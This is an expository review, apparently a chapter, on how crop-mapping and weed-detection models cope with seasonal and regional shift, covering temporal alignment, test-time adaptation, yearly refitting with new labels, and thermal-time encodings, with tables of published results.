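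LACIE itself did better than signature extension. Hall (1979) reported that the survey met or exceeded its accuracy goals for winter wheat in the United States and the Soviet Union, while spring wheat in the United States and Canada remained a partly solved problem. Analysts identified example wheat fields by eye in each segment's images, and processing became four times as efficient over the three crop years. In effect, the project got its results by reducing the work needed to produce local labels.

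### Estimating a shift in time

Satellites now return every few days, so researchers can correct for differences in timing as well as brightness. *TimeMatch* (Nyborg, Pelletier and colleagues, 2021) builds on the fact that a crop's greenness curve looks much the same in Denmark and France but falls on different dates. A network trained in one country may therefore mistake the other's spring barley for winter barley. The study used more than 300,000 parcels from Denmark, Austria and two parts of France, all from 2017, and treated only one region as labelled in each test.

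The first step is to estimate the shift as a whole number of days. The program tries every shift δ from 60 days earlier to 60 days later. For each one it adds δ to the dates of the unlabelled images and runs the old network on them. With the right shift, the curves should look familiar and the network should be confident. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, measures the opposite of confidence, so low entropy is a good sign. Confidence is not enough, though, because a network that calls every parcel wheat is confident too. TimeMatch therefore picks the δ with the lowest value of

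average H(p(y | x, δ)) + KL(C ‖ p_δ(y)).

The second term measures how far the network's predicted crop shares, p_δ(y), are from the region's real shares, C, and is zero when they agree. C is unknown without labels, so TimeMatch estimates it. It first estimates the shift with a simpler score, which rewards confident predictions spread over many crops, then classifies the parcels at that shift and counts the crops.

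The estimates look physically reasonable. The program added 32 days to line up parcels in mid-west France with the Danish calendar. In the other direction, it subtracted 35 days, using a network trained on French labels. The two networks shared no training data, and their estimates agreed to within three days.

The next step is to train on the network's own confident predictions, called pseudo-labels. TimeMatch makes two copies of the old network, a teacher and a student. The teacher classifies parcels in the new region with their dates shifted to match the old region's calendar, and TimeMatch keeps only predictions with a probability above 0.9. The student trains on those parcels with their true dates, using the teacher's predictions as labels. It also trains on labeled parcels from the old region, with their dates shifted to match the new region's calendar.

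After every step, the program updates the teacher's weights to a weighted average, 99.99% from the teacher and 0.01% from the student. As the teacher adapts to the new calendar, it needs a smaller shift, so the program re-estimates δ every 500 steps. When Nyborg and colleagues copied the student's weights into the teacher instead of averaging, macro-F1 on one route dropped from 57.4% to 49.9%.

The table gives macro-F1 in percent for each route. "Plain self-training" uses the same teacher and student without any time shift, and "local labels" means a network trained on labelled parcels from the test region.

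| Labels from → tested in | No adaptation | Plain self-training | TimeMatch | Local labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark → mid-west France | 28.3 | 24.2 | 57.4 | 74.6 |
| Denmark → southern France | 29.0 | 28.2 | 47.0 | 72.4 |
| Denmark → Austria | 43.4 | 37.4 | 61.7 | 86.9 |
| Mid-west France → Denmark | 24.9 | 26.2 | 52.1 | 90.6 |
| Mid-west France → southern France | 70.3 | 70.4 | 73.0 | 85.7 |
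| Average | 39.2 | 37.3 | 58.2 | 82.0 |

TimeMatch closed 19 of the 43 points between no adaptation and training on local labels, without using any labels from the new region. Self-training alone did slightly worse than no adaptation, because the wrong dates made the teacher's predictions poor and the student learned the mistakes. The gain thus comes from combining self-training with a correction that first improves those predictions. A simpler alternative, training the original network on randomly shifted dates so that it relies less on the calendar, reached 49.0% on average.

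Nyborg and colleagues adjusted the method's settings using labelled parcels from mid-west France, so the results on the first route are slightly too favourable. They used the same settings on the other four routes.

A bigger question is whether the method works from one year to the next, since all the images came from 2017. The Swiss greenness curves, which differed between years mainly in their dates, suggest that it could. But TimeMatch applies one shift to every crop. A warm winter may bring winter wheat forward by weeks and leave maize, which farmers have yet to sow, close to its usual dates. Nyborg and colleagues suggest separate shifts for each crop, or stretching and squeezing the calendar, as possible improvements. (Thermal time is another way of attacking the same problem.)

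### Adapting while the model is in use

TimeMatch adapts a network once, using a year of images. Test-time adaptation is unsupervised adaptation that runs continuously while the model is in use, which would suit a camera on a moving sprayer. Many image networks standardise their internal signals by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, then multiply by a learned factor γ and add a learned constant β. The mean and standard deviation normally come from the training data. The simplest form of test-time adaptation, batch normalisation at prediction time, takes them from the latest batch of new images instead. Like the LACIE correction in 1975, this amounts to a multiplication and an addition for each channel, but inside the network.

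*Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts* (Kerssies, Kılıçkaya and Vanschoren, 2022) compared this with two methods that change more of the network. TENT also changes γ and β after each batch to make the predictions more confident. CoTTA updates all the network's weights, averages them over time, and resets a few at random to their original values. Unusually, the comparison used real changes of setting, including videos of hand-held household objects indoors and outdoors.

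In an illustration with ten objects, a network trained on one indoor scene got all ten right there and none right outdoors, where its confidence in the wrong answers was quite high. Renormalising got six right outdoors, TENT seven and CoTTA eight. TENT raised the network's confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones, and it has no labels with which to correct a mistake it has learned from. Over the whole study, renormalisation was the most reliable of the three. All the methods helped more with changes in light and background than with changes in the kind of picture, such as from photographs to sketches.

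Continuous adaptation usually uses a teacher and a student again. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, write the general scheme as follows. For each new batch X_t, the current teacher supplies the pseudo-labels, Ŷ_t = f_{t−1}(X_t). The student's weights θ′_t are those that best fit the pseudo-labels, subject to a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving too far from the original model. The teacher then takes a small step towards the student,

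θ_t = (1 − α)θ_{t−1} + αθ′_t,

where α sets the size of the step. The scheme assumes pure covariate shift.

### What happened when the same conditions came back

Researchers had mostly tested these methods on a single pass through a list of conditions. Hoang and colleagues asked what happens when conditions recur, as they do on farms or for a surveillance camera running day and night. They took a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, such as deer, airplane and ship, corrupted them by computer with effects like noise and blur, and went through the same list of corruptions 20 times.

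The unadapted model had an error of 43.5%. RoTTA, a method designed for changing conditions, started at 24.6% on the first pass, but its error rose on every later pass. It was worse than the unadapted model by the seventh, at 46.2%, and reached 70.3% on the twentieth. Testing only the first pass would have suggested that adaptation nearly halved the error.

Hoang and colleagues call this collapse. A model has collapsed when its probability of predicting some set of classes has gone to zero, even though those classes still occur in the data. RoTTA's predictions became concentrated on a few classes, and it labeled almost every animal "deer" and vehicles "airplane". The only way to recover a collapsed model is to restore its original weights.

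To understand why, they studied a toy model with two classes, each a bell curve on a line, centred at 0 and 2. The model keeps its own estimate of each centre and updates it from its own pseudo-labels. Let ε be the share of points labelled 0 that really belong to class 1, and let d be the distance from the estimated centre of class 0 to the true centre of class 1, which begins at 2. The estimate keeps drifting towards the wrong class as long as

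ε > 1 − d/2.

If ε stays at 10%, the drift stops when d reaches 1.8, leaving the model slightly biased but usable. The model collapses only if the error rate keeps growing as the estimate moves, which happens easily because a worse estimate causes more wrong pseudo-labels. In their simulation, flipping a tenth of the correct class-1 pseudo-labels at each step was enough for class 0 to eventually take over the whole line, with its centre at 1. Without the flips, the model remained stable.

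According to the same analysis, classes are most at risk of merging when they are close together or when the model uses a large step size. In the photographs, the classes that merged were indeed those the original network already placed close together. By the same logic, winter wheat and winter barley would be more likely to merge than wheat and maize.

Their remedy, PeTTA, measures how far the model has drifted by comparing, for each class, the average internal features of recent images with the averages from before deployment. It converts the distance into a number γ between 0 and 1 and sets λ = γλ₀ and α = (1 − γ)α₀, so that a model that has drifted far is pulled back harder and changes more slowly. An extra term discourages predictions that differ from the original model's. PeTTA's error was 24.3% on the first pass and 23.0% on the twentieth. The extra term accounts for much of the gain.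 Average error was 42.6% without the extra term or the λ penalty, 25.4% with only the extra term, and 22.8% with the full method.

Hoang and colleagues do not claim that PeTTA rules out accumulating errors. It also needs statistics from the original training conditions and a small store of recent images balanced across classes. They included the store because their test stream came in runs dominated by a few classes, which made some other methods fail on the first pass. CoTTA began with an error rate of 82.2%, almost twice that of the untouched model. A sprayer crossing a soybean field would produce this sort of stream, with thousands of frames of the same crop and one or two weed species.

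### Resetting part of the model

If collapse cannot be undone, an obvious precaution is to restore the original weights at regular intervals. This works, but it discards anything useful the model has learned, and the resets are not timed to when trouble starts. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset only part of the model, and only when it seems close to collapse.

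For each batch, their program measures how concentrated the predictions are on a few classes. If the concentration is above its running average, a reset restores the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels begins. The further the concentration is above the average, the more layers the reset restores. In a network with 15 layers, a reset proportion of one half restores the last 8. A penalty also pulls the weights that mattered most for earlier conditions back towards their accumulated values.

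The table shows percent accuracy on two tests that use artificially corrupted photographs from 1,000 classes. The first is a long stream in which severe corruptions blend into one another. The second repeats four corruptions 20 times. ROID is an existing method that keeps mixing some of the original weights back into the model.

| Method | Hard stream | Cycle 1 | Cycle 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 1.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
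| PeTTA | 6.0 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| ROID | 12.5 | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| ROID with full resets on a timetable | 15.4 | 35.6 | 35.8 |
| ROID with selective resets | 22.2 | 35.7 | 43.0 |

The last column is most relevant to seasons. With full resets, the model was no better on the twentieth cycle than on the first. With selective resets, it gained seven points, so it retained something useful from one cycle to the next. Selective resets also did better when Lim and colleagues let each corruption last for a random length of time. On the hard stream, selective resets reached 21.6%, compared with 16.5% for no resets and 16.0% for full resets.

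PeTTA's low scores here are surprising because Hoang and colleagues had found it clearly better than periodic resets on a similar stream, at 36% accuracy against 25%. The groups also disagree on how harmful repetition is. EATA, a method both tested, fell from 40% to 1% accuracy over Hoang's 20 cycles but rose from 31% to 36% over Lim's. The tests used different sets of corruptions and different settings, and it is not clear which of these explains the disagreement. Until that is known, a good result on one recurring stream is weak evidence about another.

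Lim and colleagues acknowledge that, without labels, a program cannot distinguish a collapsing model from data that contain few classes, because both produce concentrated predictions. No choice of settings removes this difficulty. Their running average handles imbalance that is always present, but not the sudden change when a sprayer passes from a weedy corner into clean soybean, which would probably trigger a reset. Lim and colleagues argue that a mistaken reset does little harm, and in their tests extra resets even raised accuracy, but that may not hold for a weed detector whose adapted version was working well.

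Both recurring tests use synthetic corruptions, and neither includes images of farm fields. This makes them cleaner experiments but also easier ones, because the corruptions don't change the correct labels; a blurred photograph of a deer is still a photograph of a deer. The repeated conditions are also identical each time, whereas summers differ from year to year. The tests show that a method can fail slowly and badly under repetition, but they provide little evidence about the accuracy to expect on a farm.

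### What has to be true

Behind all these methods lies the same assumption, that there is some correction T after which an image means what it would have meant in training:

P_new(y | T(x) = z) = P_old(y | x = z).

For LACIE, T was a stretch and an offset in each band, and for TimeMatch it is a number of days. Researchers can find T without labels when it is this simple and applies to every crop alike. Soil moisture did not meet the second condition, because it affected some covers more than others. With volunteer corn, the image has not changed, so no adjustment to it can help.

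The model's initial predictions must also be mostly right, or become so once the correction is applied. Confidence is a poor guide to this, because a model can be confidently wrong under shift, as in the outdoor example. Adaptation is therefore safest where it is least needed. A crop-mapping model loses only a few points between similar years, so its predictions are good enough to learn from. A leaf-disease network trained on laboratory photographs has a macro-F1 of about 6% in the field, so it would mostly be training on wrong labels. TimeMatch is the best counterexample, since it more than doubled a score of 28%, but it relied on prior knowledge that crop calendars shift.

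The view is strongest, then, for changes that researchers understand physically and can describe with a few numbers, such as haze or a uniformly early spring. Even then, a model adapted without labels can do much worse than one trained on local labels. The French network scored 52% in Denmark after adaptation, while a network trained on Danish labels scored 91%. For weed detectors, a few labels from the new field have helped more than unsupervised adaptation. Labels are hard to avoid in any case, because Nyborg and colleagues and Lim and colleagues both used some to choose their methods' settings, and without any, a farmer or agency would have no direct way to check whether adapting had made the model better or worse.

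## The view that every season needs new labels and a new fit

Nobody can list in advance all the ways next year's fields will differ from this year's. One response is to refit the model each season by training it again, wholly or partly, on newly labelled data. Refitting doesn't require knowing what has changed. If rain has darkened the soil, the new labels show what wheat looks like on dark soil. If the same image now has a different correct answer, the new labels show that too, which unlabelled images cannot do. The wheat inventory of the 1970s switched to local labels after signature extension failed, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) still relies on them.

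### The Cropland Data Layer

USDA's National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS) has mapped the crops of the whole contiguous United States every year since 2008. Long and colleagues took their labels from this map, the Cropland Data Layer, which gives each pixel one of more than 100 categories of crop or other land cover. The pixels were 30 metres wide through the 2023 map and have been 10 metres wide since.

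According to *Cropland Data Layers*, USDA NASS's guide to the map, the crop labels come from farmers enrolled in programmes of USDA's Farm Service Agency, who report during the growing season what they are growing and on how many acres. The Farm Service Agency stores these reports with digital field boundaries, so NASS can lay them over satellite images. NASS trains the classifier on part of this data and checks the map against a separate part. Forests, towns and lakes have no such reports, so their labels come from another national land-cover map.

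The images come from the Landsat 8, Landsat 9 and Sentinel-2 satellites. For every ten days of the season, software takes the median of each pixel's cloud-free readings in each colour band and in NDVI. A random forest learns to assign a crop from this series and from the land's elevation, tree cover and paved area. NASS trains each year on local data, so the classifier does not have to transfer between regions or years. NASS has changed the type of classifier twice, from a maximum-likelihood method to decision trees in about 2006 and to random forests with the 2024 map, but it still uses new labels every year.

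The table shows the overall accuracy that NASS has published for the crop categories.

| Map year | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.6 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 81.6 | 80.9 | 81.6 | 77.5 | 75.4 |

These figures are lower than the 85 to 95% that NASS gives for the major crops because they also include hay, double crops and dozens of minor crops. Accuracy stayed within three points across the eight seasons from 2016 to 2023. This would be expected if refitting works, but there is no comparison with an unchanged classifier, so the figures don't show how much refitting contributed.

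The four-point fall in 2024 is hard to interpret because NASS changed the classifier, the pixel size and the test that year. Earlier tests used the same number of checking points in every state, while the new one gives large states more points and matches each state's mix of cropland and other land. The further two-point fall in 2025 is more worrying because NASS used the new test in both years. A difficult season or a change in the data could explain it, but the totals are not enough to tell which.

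### What the practice costs

Labels were once the main expense. Until 2006, NASS relied on its June survey, in which staff visited randomly chosen areas of land and asked farmers what they were planting. The answers were accurate, but a national field survey is slow and expensive, so this one covered little land, and staff then had to digitise every surveyed field by hand. When NASS extended the map to more states around 2000, it looked for outside partners who could supply an analyst and a computer.

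The Farm Service Agency's reports removed most of that cost, because farmers file them anyway. But the reports are not a random sample, and they over-represent crops that qualify for subsidies. USDA also cannot share them, partly because of a 2008 law, so outside researchers who want American crop labels tend to train on the published map, including its errors. A country without such a reporting system would have to pay for something like the old June survey every year.

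New labels and a new fit each season also take time. NASS released the 2025 map on 27 February 2026, months after the harvest. It also makes earlier internal versions, which by 2009 supplied acreage estimates for winter wheat in June and for corn, soybeans, rice and cotton from August. Pixel counts usually underestimate acreage, so NASS corrects the totals for these estimates with a regression that relates the map to acreages from its surveys.

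USDA may soon rely more on satellites. On 1 September, its press release *Secretary Rollins Unveils Plan to Modernize Agricultural Data Collection and Put Farmers* (2026) announced a plan to modernise how the department collects farm data. A week later, St. James (2026) wrote in *USDA Tests Satellites and AI For Crop Estimates* that satellites and AI could improve crop estimates and reduce reliance on surveys of producers. In October, NASA and USDA signed a five-year agreement to examine the role of satellite data in crop statistics, but EconoTimes' *NASA and USDA Sign Five-Year Pact to Explore Satellite Crop Data* (2026) reports that it commits neither agency to projects or spending.

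Cutting surveys will be harder than it sounds if the present method continues, because the classifier learns from what farmers report and NASS uses survey data to correct the acreage estimates. Satellites reduce the number of farmers NASS must survey, but it still has to survey some every year.

Yearly refitting also can't produce a reliable map in May, because many of the labels don't exist yet. USDA NASS's *Research and Science* page lists several attempts to fill this gap, including a 2021 paper on classifying crops before and during the season with a model trained on archived maps. Any such model depends on past seasons resembling the present one.

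### Twenty-five labelled tiles

Weed detectors have no yearly declarations to learn from, so it matters how few labels are enough to refit them. Prabhakar and colleagues tested this with drone photographs taken from 25 feet above two crops in the same part of Mississippi. For soybean they used an existing set of 637 photographs, cut into 1,628 tiles, with boxes drawn around the pigweed. For cotton they flew their own survey by the same procedure and marked the weeds by hand in 590 photographs, cut into 5,706 tiles. They added two public collections, CoFly-WeedDB (207 drone photographs) and CottonWeedDet12 (5,648 ground-level photographs).

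They trained a detector on one collection and tested it on another, first without adapting it. They then tried two kinds of unsupervised adaptation, which continued training on labelled images from the old field and unlabelled images from the new one. Adversarial alignment adds a small network that learns to identify an image's field from the detector's internal features, and trains the detector to make the two fields indistinguishable. Distillation uses a teacher and a student, as TimeMatch does. They also fine-tuned the original detector on 5, 10 or 25 labelled tiles from the new field, repeating this with four or five random choices of tiles.

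The table gives mAP50 on the new field. "Adapted" is the better of the two unsupervised methods, "all" means fine-tuning on the new field's entire training set, and "local only" is a detector trained on that set without pretraining on another weed collection.

| Trained on → tested on | Unchanged | Adapted | 5 tiles | 10 tiles | 25 tiles | All | Local only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton → soybean | 57.8 | 50.3 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 80.0 | 84.9 | 76.8 |
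| CottonWeedDet12 → soybean | 6.0 | 9.6 | 40.9 | 56.8 | 65.4 | 84.9 | 76.8 |
| CoFly → soybean | 4.1 | 16.7 | 37.2 | 49.5 | 62.9 | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Soybean → cotton | 7.5 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 35.1 | 37.4 |
| CottonWeedDet12 → cotton | 1.5 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 43.2 | 37.4 |
| CoFly → cotton | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 41.3 | 37.4 |

Unsupervised adaptation from cotton to soybean made the detector worse. Distillation lowered its score from 57.8 to 50.3, and alignment lowered it to 42.8. Five labelled soybean tiles worked better than either method, and 25, which an agronomist could probably label in an afternoon, raised the score to 80.0, slightly above that of a detector trained only on the full soybean set. Fine-tuning the cotton detector on all the soybean tiles gave 84.9, eight points more than training on soybean alone, so the old data still helped.

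The reverse transfer failed. The soybean detector scored 7.5 on cotton and only 9.4 after training on 25 labelled tiles. Even a detector trained on the whole cotton set reached only 37.4, so the cotton photographs are themselves hard. Starting from soybean did not raise that score. The number of labels a new field needs can therefore vary widely, and a farmer who relied on the soybean result alone would have had the wrong idea about cotton.

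Adaptation sometimes helped. When the target was CottonWeedDet12, distillation raised the cotton detector's score from 31.8 to 42.3 and the soybean detector's from 18.8 to 36.9, but it cut the CoFly detector's from 14.3 to 6.3. Prabhakar and colleagues ran the adaptation software with its default settings and say that tuning might improve the results. They also note that the people who run weed detectors are often agronomists, and that it is hard to recommend a method to them if it needs expert tuning.

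The test somewhat favoured both approaches, because Prabhakar and colleagues kept the version of each adapted or fine-tuned detector that scored best on labelled validation images from the new field. "25 tiles" therefore means 25 tiles for training plus a further labelled set for choosing the version, and the "unsupervised" methods used that set as well. The loss from cotton to soybean is more striking because adaptation hurt even when labels helped to pick the best version. The choice of tiles also mattered, since with five tiles the CoFly detector's scores on soybean had a standard deviation of 15 points between draws. The study did not test the same crop in a second year, so its results are more relevant to crop rotation than to weather.

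### Which seasons to train on

Once a developer has a few seasons of labels, they have to decide which to train on. They can use only the most recent data (a sliding window), all of it (a full history), or the earlier seasons that resemble the present one.

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that seasons come in two types, early springs and late ones. A model fitted to one type scores 90 on that type and 60 on the other, while a model trained on both scores 80 on either. The developer must choose in spring, before the new season has any labels. If the chance that last year's type repeats is p, refitting on last year alone has an expected score of

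90p + 60(1 − p) = 60 + 30p.

This beats the pooled model's 80 only if p is greater than 2/3.

| Pattern of seasons | p | Latest season only | All seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The types alternate | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Each year is a fair coin toss | 0.5 | 75 | 80 |
| Four years in five are early, at random | 0.68 | 80.4 | 80 |
| The type persists nine times in ten | 0.9 | 87 | 80 |

If early springs are as common as in the third row and one year does not influence the next, always using the early-spring model would score 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84. Refitting on the latest season does worse because after every late spring it produces a late-spring model, although the next spring will probably be early. This approach works better only when conditions persist, as they would after a lasting change such as a new camera or a new variety.

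The threshold of 2/3 comes from the invented scores, and in general it is (pooled score − 60) / 30. A large pooled network might identify the type of season from the images and handle both types almost as well as a specialist. If the pooled model scored 88, refitting on the latest season would do better only when p was above 0.93. If it scored 75, refitting would match it at p = 0.5.

The evidence from farms is thin. Long and colleagues saw a gain from mixing two years of training data, which favours pooling. In other fields, the latest data alone often do just as well. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) compared training on a sliding window of recent data with training on the full history. It used three public datasets from data centres, where random forests predict which hard drives or computing jobs will fail. Accuracy was the same on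 the hard drives. The sliding window was one point better on one set of jobs, and the full history was at most 1.5 points better on the other. Training on recent data alone used up to 25% less energy.

But those datasets are a poor guide to seasons. They cover 12 months, two months and 29 days, so none includes the same season twice, and old data had little chance to become useful again. Majidi and colleagues describe a case where old data would help. If servers fail more often in certain busy periods of the year, a full history includes earlier busy periods that a sliding window may have dropped.

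### Refitting on a schedule or when something changes

A developer also has to decide whether to refit at fixed intervals or only when a program finds that the data have changed. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues compared the two approaches using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses no labels and measures how far a feature's distribution in the new data has moved from its distribution in the training data. They ran the test separately on all the features, on only the most important ones, and on a compressed summary of them all.

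On the jobs from Alibaba's data centre, the version that monitored the most important features gave the best accuracy and used about 40% less energy than weekly refitting. The version that monitored every feature never raised an alarm, and its model was at least four points less accurate than the refitted ones. On Google's jobs, monitoring every feature worked best, while the other two versions raised alarms so often that they used more energy than daily refitting. The tests themselves took under 4% of the energy, so the problems came from false or missing alarms.

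The retraining schedule for a crop map is largely fixed because the declarations arrive once a year. If a drift alarm went off in April, the agency would have nothing new to train on. The schedule for a weed detector is more flexible. Somebody has to go out and label tiles, so a reliable alarm would help decide when the trip is worthwhile.

### Remembering earlier conditions

In the example, a developer who kept both specialist models could score higher than with either window. If r is the chance of choosing the right model for the coming season, the expected score is 60 + 30r. The formula and the 2/3 threshold are the same as before, but r now depends on recognising the season, not on the season repeating. If the types alternate and the developer knows it, r is 1 and the score is 90.

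*DriftGAN* (Fellicious, Julka and colleagues, 2024) tries to recognise old and new conditions without labels, using two networks trained against each other. The generator predicts the next item from a run of recent data. The discriminator assigns each item to one of the conditions seen so far, or to a class for anything new, which it learns partly from the generator's artificial items. If every item in a batch goes to the same class, and that class is not the current condition, the program declares a shift. If the condition is an old one, the program adds the stored data from its last appearance to the new training set. If the condition is new, the discriminator gains another output and trains again.

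Fellicious and colleagues tested the method on eight standard data streams, including electricity prices, spam and flight delays, and compared it with published scores for OCDD, the strongest earlier method that doesn't need labels. OCDD detects shifts but keeps no record of past ones.

| Data stream | Never refitted | Refitted on a schedule | OCDD | DriftGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 56.4 | 75.4 | 86.2 | 79.9 |
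| Poker | 50.1 | 63.1 | 76.6 | 77.0 |
| Cover Type | 47.7 | 55.5 | 88.4 | 82.5 |
| Rialto | 10.0 | 51.0 | 66.7 | 54.8 |
| Spam | 66.5 | 75.8 | 87.0 | 89.3 |
| Phishing | 83.5 | 89.2 | 90.6 | 91.4 |
| Airlines | 56.1 | 59.7 | 63.2 | 65.6 |
| Outdoor | 15.2 | 12.0 | 62.2 | 62.6 |

DriftGAN was more accurate than OCDD on five of the eight data streams, by 0.3 to 2.4 points, but less accurate on the other three, by 6 to 12 points. Averaged over all eight, OCDD was about two points ahead. DriftGAN detected no shift in the flight data, so its higher accuracy there did not come from remembering earlier conditions. Some of the comparisons are uneven because Fellicious and colleagues used only the first 50,000 items of the largest streams. DriftGAN also takes longer to train with each new condition it encounters, and it has to store the old data.

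These results are also hard to apply to farming because the classifier received the correct label right after each prediction and learned from it, whereas labels for crop maps take months to arrive. DriftGAN could in principle still help during those months by supplying labelled data from a similar past season, but the tests did not measure this.

Majidi and colleagues store models instead of data. Their tool, SimReuse, splits a series into segments using the strongest repeating cycle it finds between two weeks and nine months long. Before a new segment begins, the tool forecasts the segment's data, either by exponential smoothing, a weighted average that gives recent values more weight, or by assuming that the segment will resemble the last one. It then measures how far this forecast is from each stored segment and, if it finds a close match, reuses the model trained on that segment.

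SimReuse saved only about 12% over triggered retraining, far less than it saved over scheduled retraining. Both savings are in computing time, not labelling. Two of the five datasets cover only 2020, so they can't be used to test whether a model from one summer works in the next.

Choosing a stored model is easiest when something other than the images identifies the condition. A farmer who alternates corn and soybean knows in spring which crop is in the ground, and can load the detector fitted to that crop two summers earlier. The farmer has no such advance knowledge of the season's weather. Even with seven years of labels, as in Switzerland, grouping seasons by whether the spring was warm or cool and the summer wet or dry would leave fewer than two seasons per group on average. A model fitted to so few may learn the peculiarities of those particular seasons along with the features common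 to that type of season.

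## The view that time should be measured by crop growth

Seven years are too few to sort into types of season, but sorting may be unnecessary if crops develop in much the same way in warm and cool years, only faster in warm ones. On this view, much of the seasonal shift in crop maps comes from indexing satellite images by date, and it should shrink once engineers order the images by growth stage instead.

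### Thermal time

Agronomists measure a plant's development by the warmth it has accumulated. Thermal time on day d is the running sum

thermal time(d) = Σ max(T_i − T_base, 0), over days i = 1 to d,

where T_i is the mean temperature of day i, usually the average of its highest and lowest readings. The base temperature, T_base, is the level below which the crop hardly develops, and the unit is the growing degree-day. With a base of 0 °C, a day at 8 °C adds 8 degree-days and a day at −3 °C adds none.

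Counting from 1 January with a base of 0 °C, winter wheat at a mean temperature of 5 °C accumulates 450 degree-days in 90 days, by 31 March. At 7.5 °C it takes 60 days, until 1 March. A classifier that indexes images by date and was trained in the cooler conditions will therefore receive, at the start of March, images like those in its training data from the end of the month.

The lead also changes during the season. By 31 March the warmer year has accumulated 675 degree-days, 225 more than the cooler one. If every later day averages 15 °C in both years, those 225 degree-days equal only 15 days of growth, so wheat that was a month early in March is two weeks early in June. A correction by a fixed number of days, like the one in TimeMatch, would be wrong for part of the season, whereas thermal time gives the right correction throughout.

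Real curves roughly follow this pattern. When Turkoglu and colleagues plotted the greenness of their Swiss parcels against accumulated warmth, most of the gap between the 2021 and 2022 curves disappeared.

### Reading the stage from the greenness curve

The greenness curve, like temperature, is a guide to a plant's growth stage. Kerner, Sahajpal and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Resilient In-Season Crop Type Classification in Multispectral Satellite Observations*. The 2019 season was a good test because snow and heavy rain that spring flooded much of the American Midwest, and farmers planted one to two months late. Kerner and colleagues trained models to separate corn, soybean and everything else using data from 2017 and 2018, when planting was on time, and tested them on 2019 data for about 12,000 square kilometres of northern Illinois.

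Their method, growth-stage normalisation, gives the classifier data from three days per pixel, chosen from that pixel's own NDVI series. Greenup is the day in the first half of the series after which greenness rises fastest. Senescence is the later day after which it falls fastest, and the peak is the greenest day in between. For each day, the classifier receives six optical bands, two indices of water content and two radar measurements. The images of two neighbouring fields may therefore come from different weeks. For comparison, Kerner and colleagues gave the same models images from about 1 June, 29 July and the end of September for every pixel.

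The table shows overall accuracy in 2019, in percent. The patch network uses the pixels around the one it classifies, the sequence network processes the three days in order, and the combined network does both.

| Model | Fixed dates | Growth stages |
|---|---|---|
| Combined network | 55.9 | 82.8 |
| Patch network | 65.1 | 82.1 |
| Sequence network | 48.8 | 76.3 |
| Random forest | 82.8 | 83.7 |

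The neural networks gained 17 to 28 points. The combined network found only 11% of the corn with fixed dates and 73% with growth stages. Adding the number of days between greenup and senescence, which differs between corn and soybean, raised the network's accuracy to 85.4%.

The random forest gained less than a point because it already performed well in the late season. Kerner and colleagues suggest that random forests extrapolate better to late planting because they do not model the order of their inputs. Long and colleagues found the opposite in their difficult year, when random forests generally lost more than neural networks and benefited from a series centred on peak greenness. The conflict may arise from the inputs, since one study used three days and the other used 23 weekly steps. In either case, the benefit of alignment depends heavily on the classifier, and a 27-point gain over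 one weak baseline overstates it.

Long and colleagues also found that within a single year, when no alignment is needed, the peak-centred series was slightly less accurate than weekly images at fixed dates. They suspect the "other" class is responsible, since bare ground and water have no meaningful peak. At the two sites where 2022 resembled 2023, the best transferred models used fixed dates.

Another difficulty is that growth stages become visible only as they pass. A peak can be recognised only once greenness has started to fall, which in Illinois was on average after 4 August. The patch network reached 82.8% accuracy using only greenup and the peak. The best model using greenup alone was a random forest, at 69.0%. Kerner and colleagues also tried giving the mid-season random forest the number of days from greenup to peak, and its accuracy fell from 76.5% to 32.8%. The late crops had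 probably grown at an unusual pace, so an interval learned in normal years was misleading.

### Replacing the date inside the network

Another option is to leave the images alone and change the time attached to each. An attention stage, of the kind in U-TAE, weights every image in a series but does not register their order. Designers therefore add a positional encoding to each image's features, a list of numbers computed from its date t:

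sin(ω_1 t), cos(ω_1 t), sin(ω_2 t), cos(ω_2 t), …

The frequencies ω range from high to low, so every date gets a distinct pattern. *Generalized Classification of Satellite Image Time Series with Thermal Positional Encoding* (Nyborg, Pelletier and Assent, 2022) replaced t with thermal time, using a base of 0 °C and counting any temperature above 30 °C as 30 °C because growth gets no faster beyond that.

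Removing the dates would also prevent a mismatch between regions, but it would discard a useful clue. Spring barley and winter barley look alike and differ mainly in when they grow. Thermal time keeps this difference, because within any region the spring crop still reaches each stage after more accumulated warmth than the winter crop. It also brings Danish and French winter wheat close together.

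Nyborg and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on TimeMatch, used its 2017 parcels and added daily temperatures from a European weather grid. They trained on three regions and tested on the fourth, holding out each region in turn. The table gives macro-F1 in percent over nine classes. "Random shifts" means training on randomly shifted dates, as in the TimeMatch study, and the last column shows a network also trained on labelled parcels from the test region.

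| Test region | Calendar date | No date | Random shifts | Thermal time | Labels from all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 68.3 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 94.6 |
| Denmark | 55.4 | 66.3 | 71.6 | 80.3 | 92.0 |
| Mid-west France | 74.6 | 79.3 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 93.1 |
| Southern France | 73.5 | 74.0 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 87.4 |
| Average | 68.0 | 75.9 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 91.8 |

Using thermal time instead of calendar dates gained 15 points, about two thirds of what labels from the test region would have gained. About half of that gain came from removing the date, so a misleading date was worse than no date. The images partly reveal the season even without a date, since winter scenes look different from summer ones. Random shifts, which need no temperature data, came within 3.4 points of thermal time on average.

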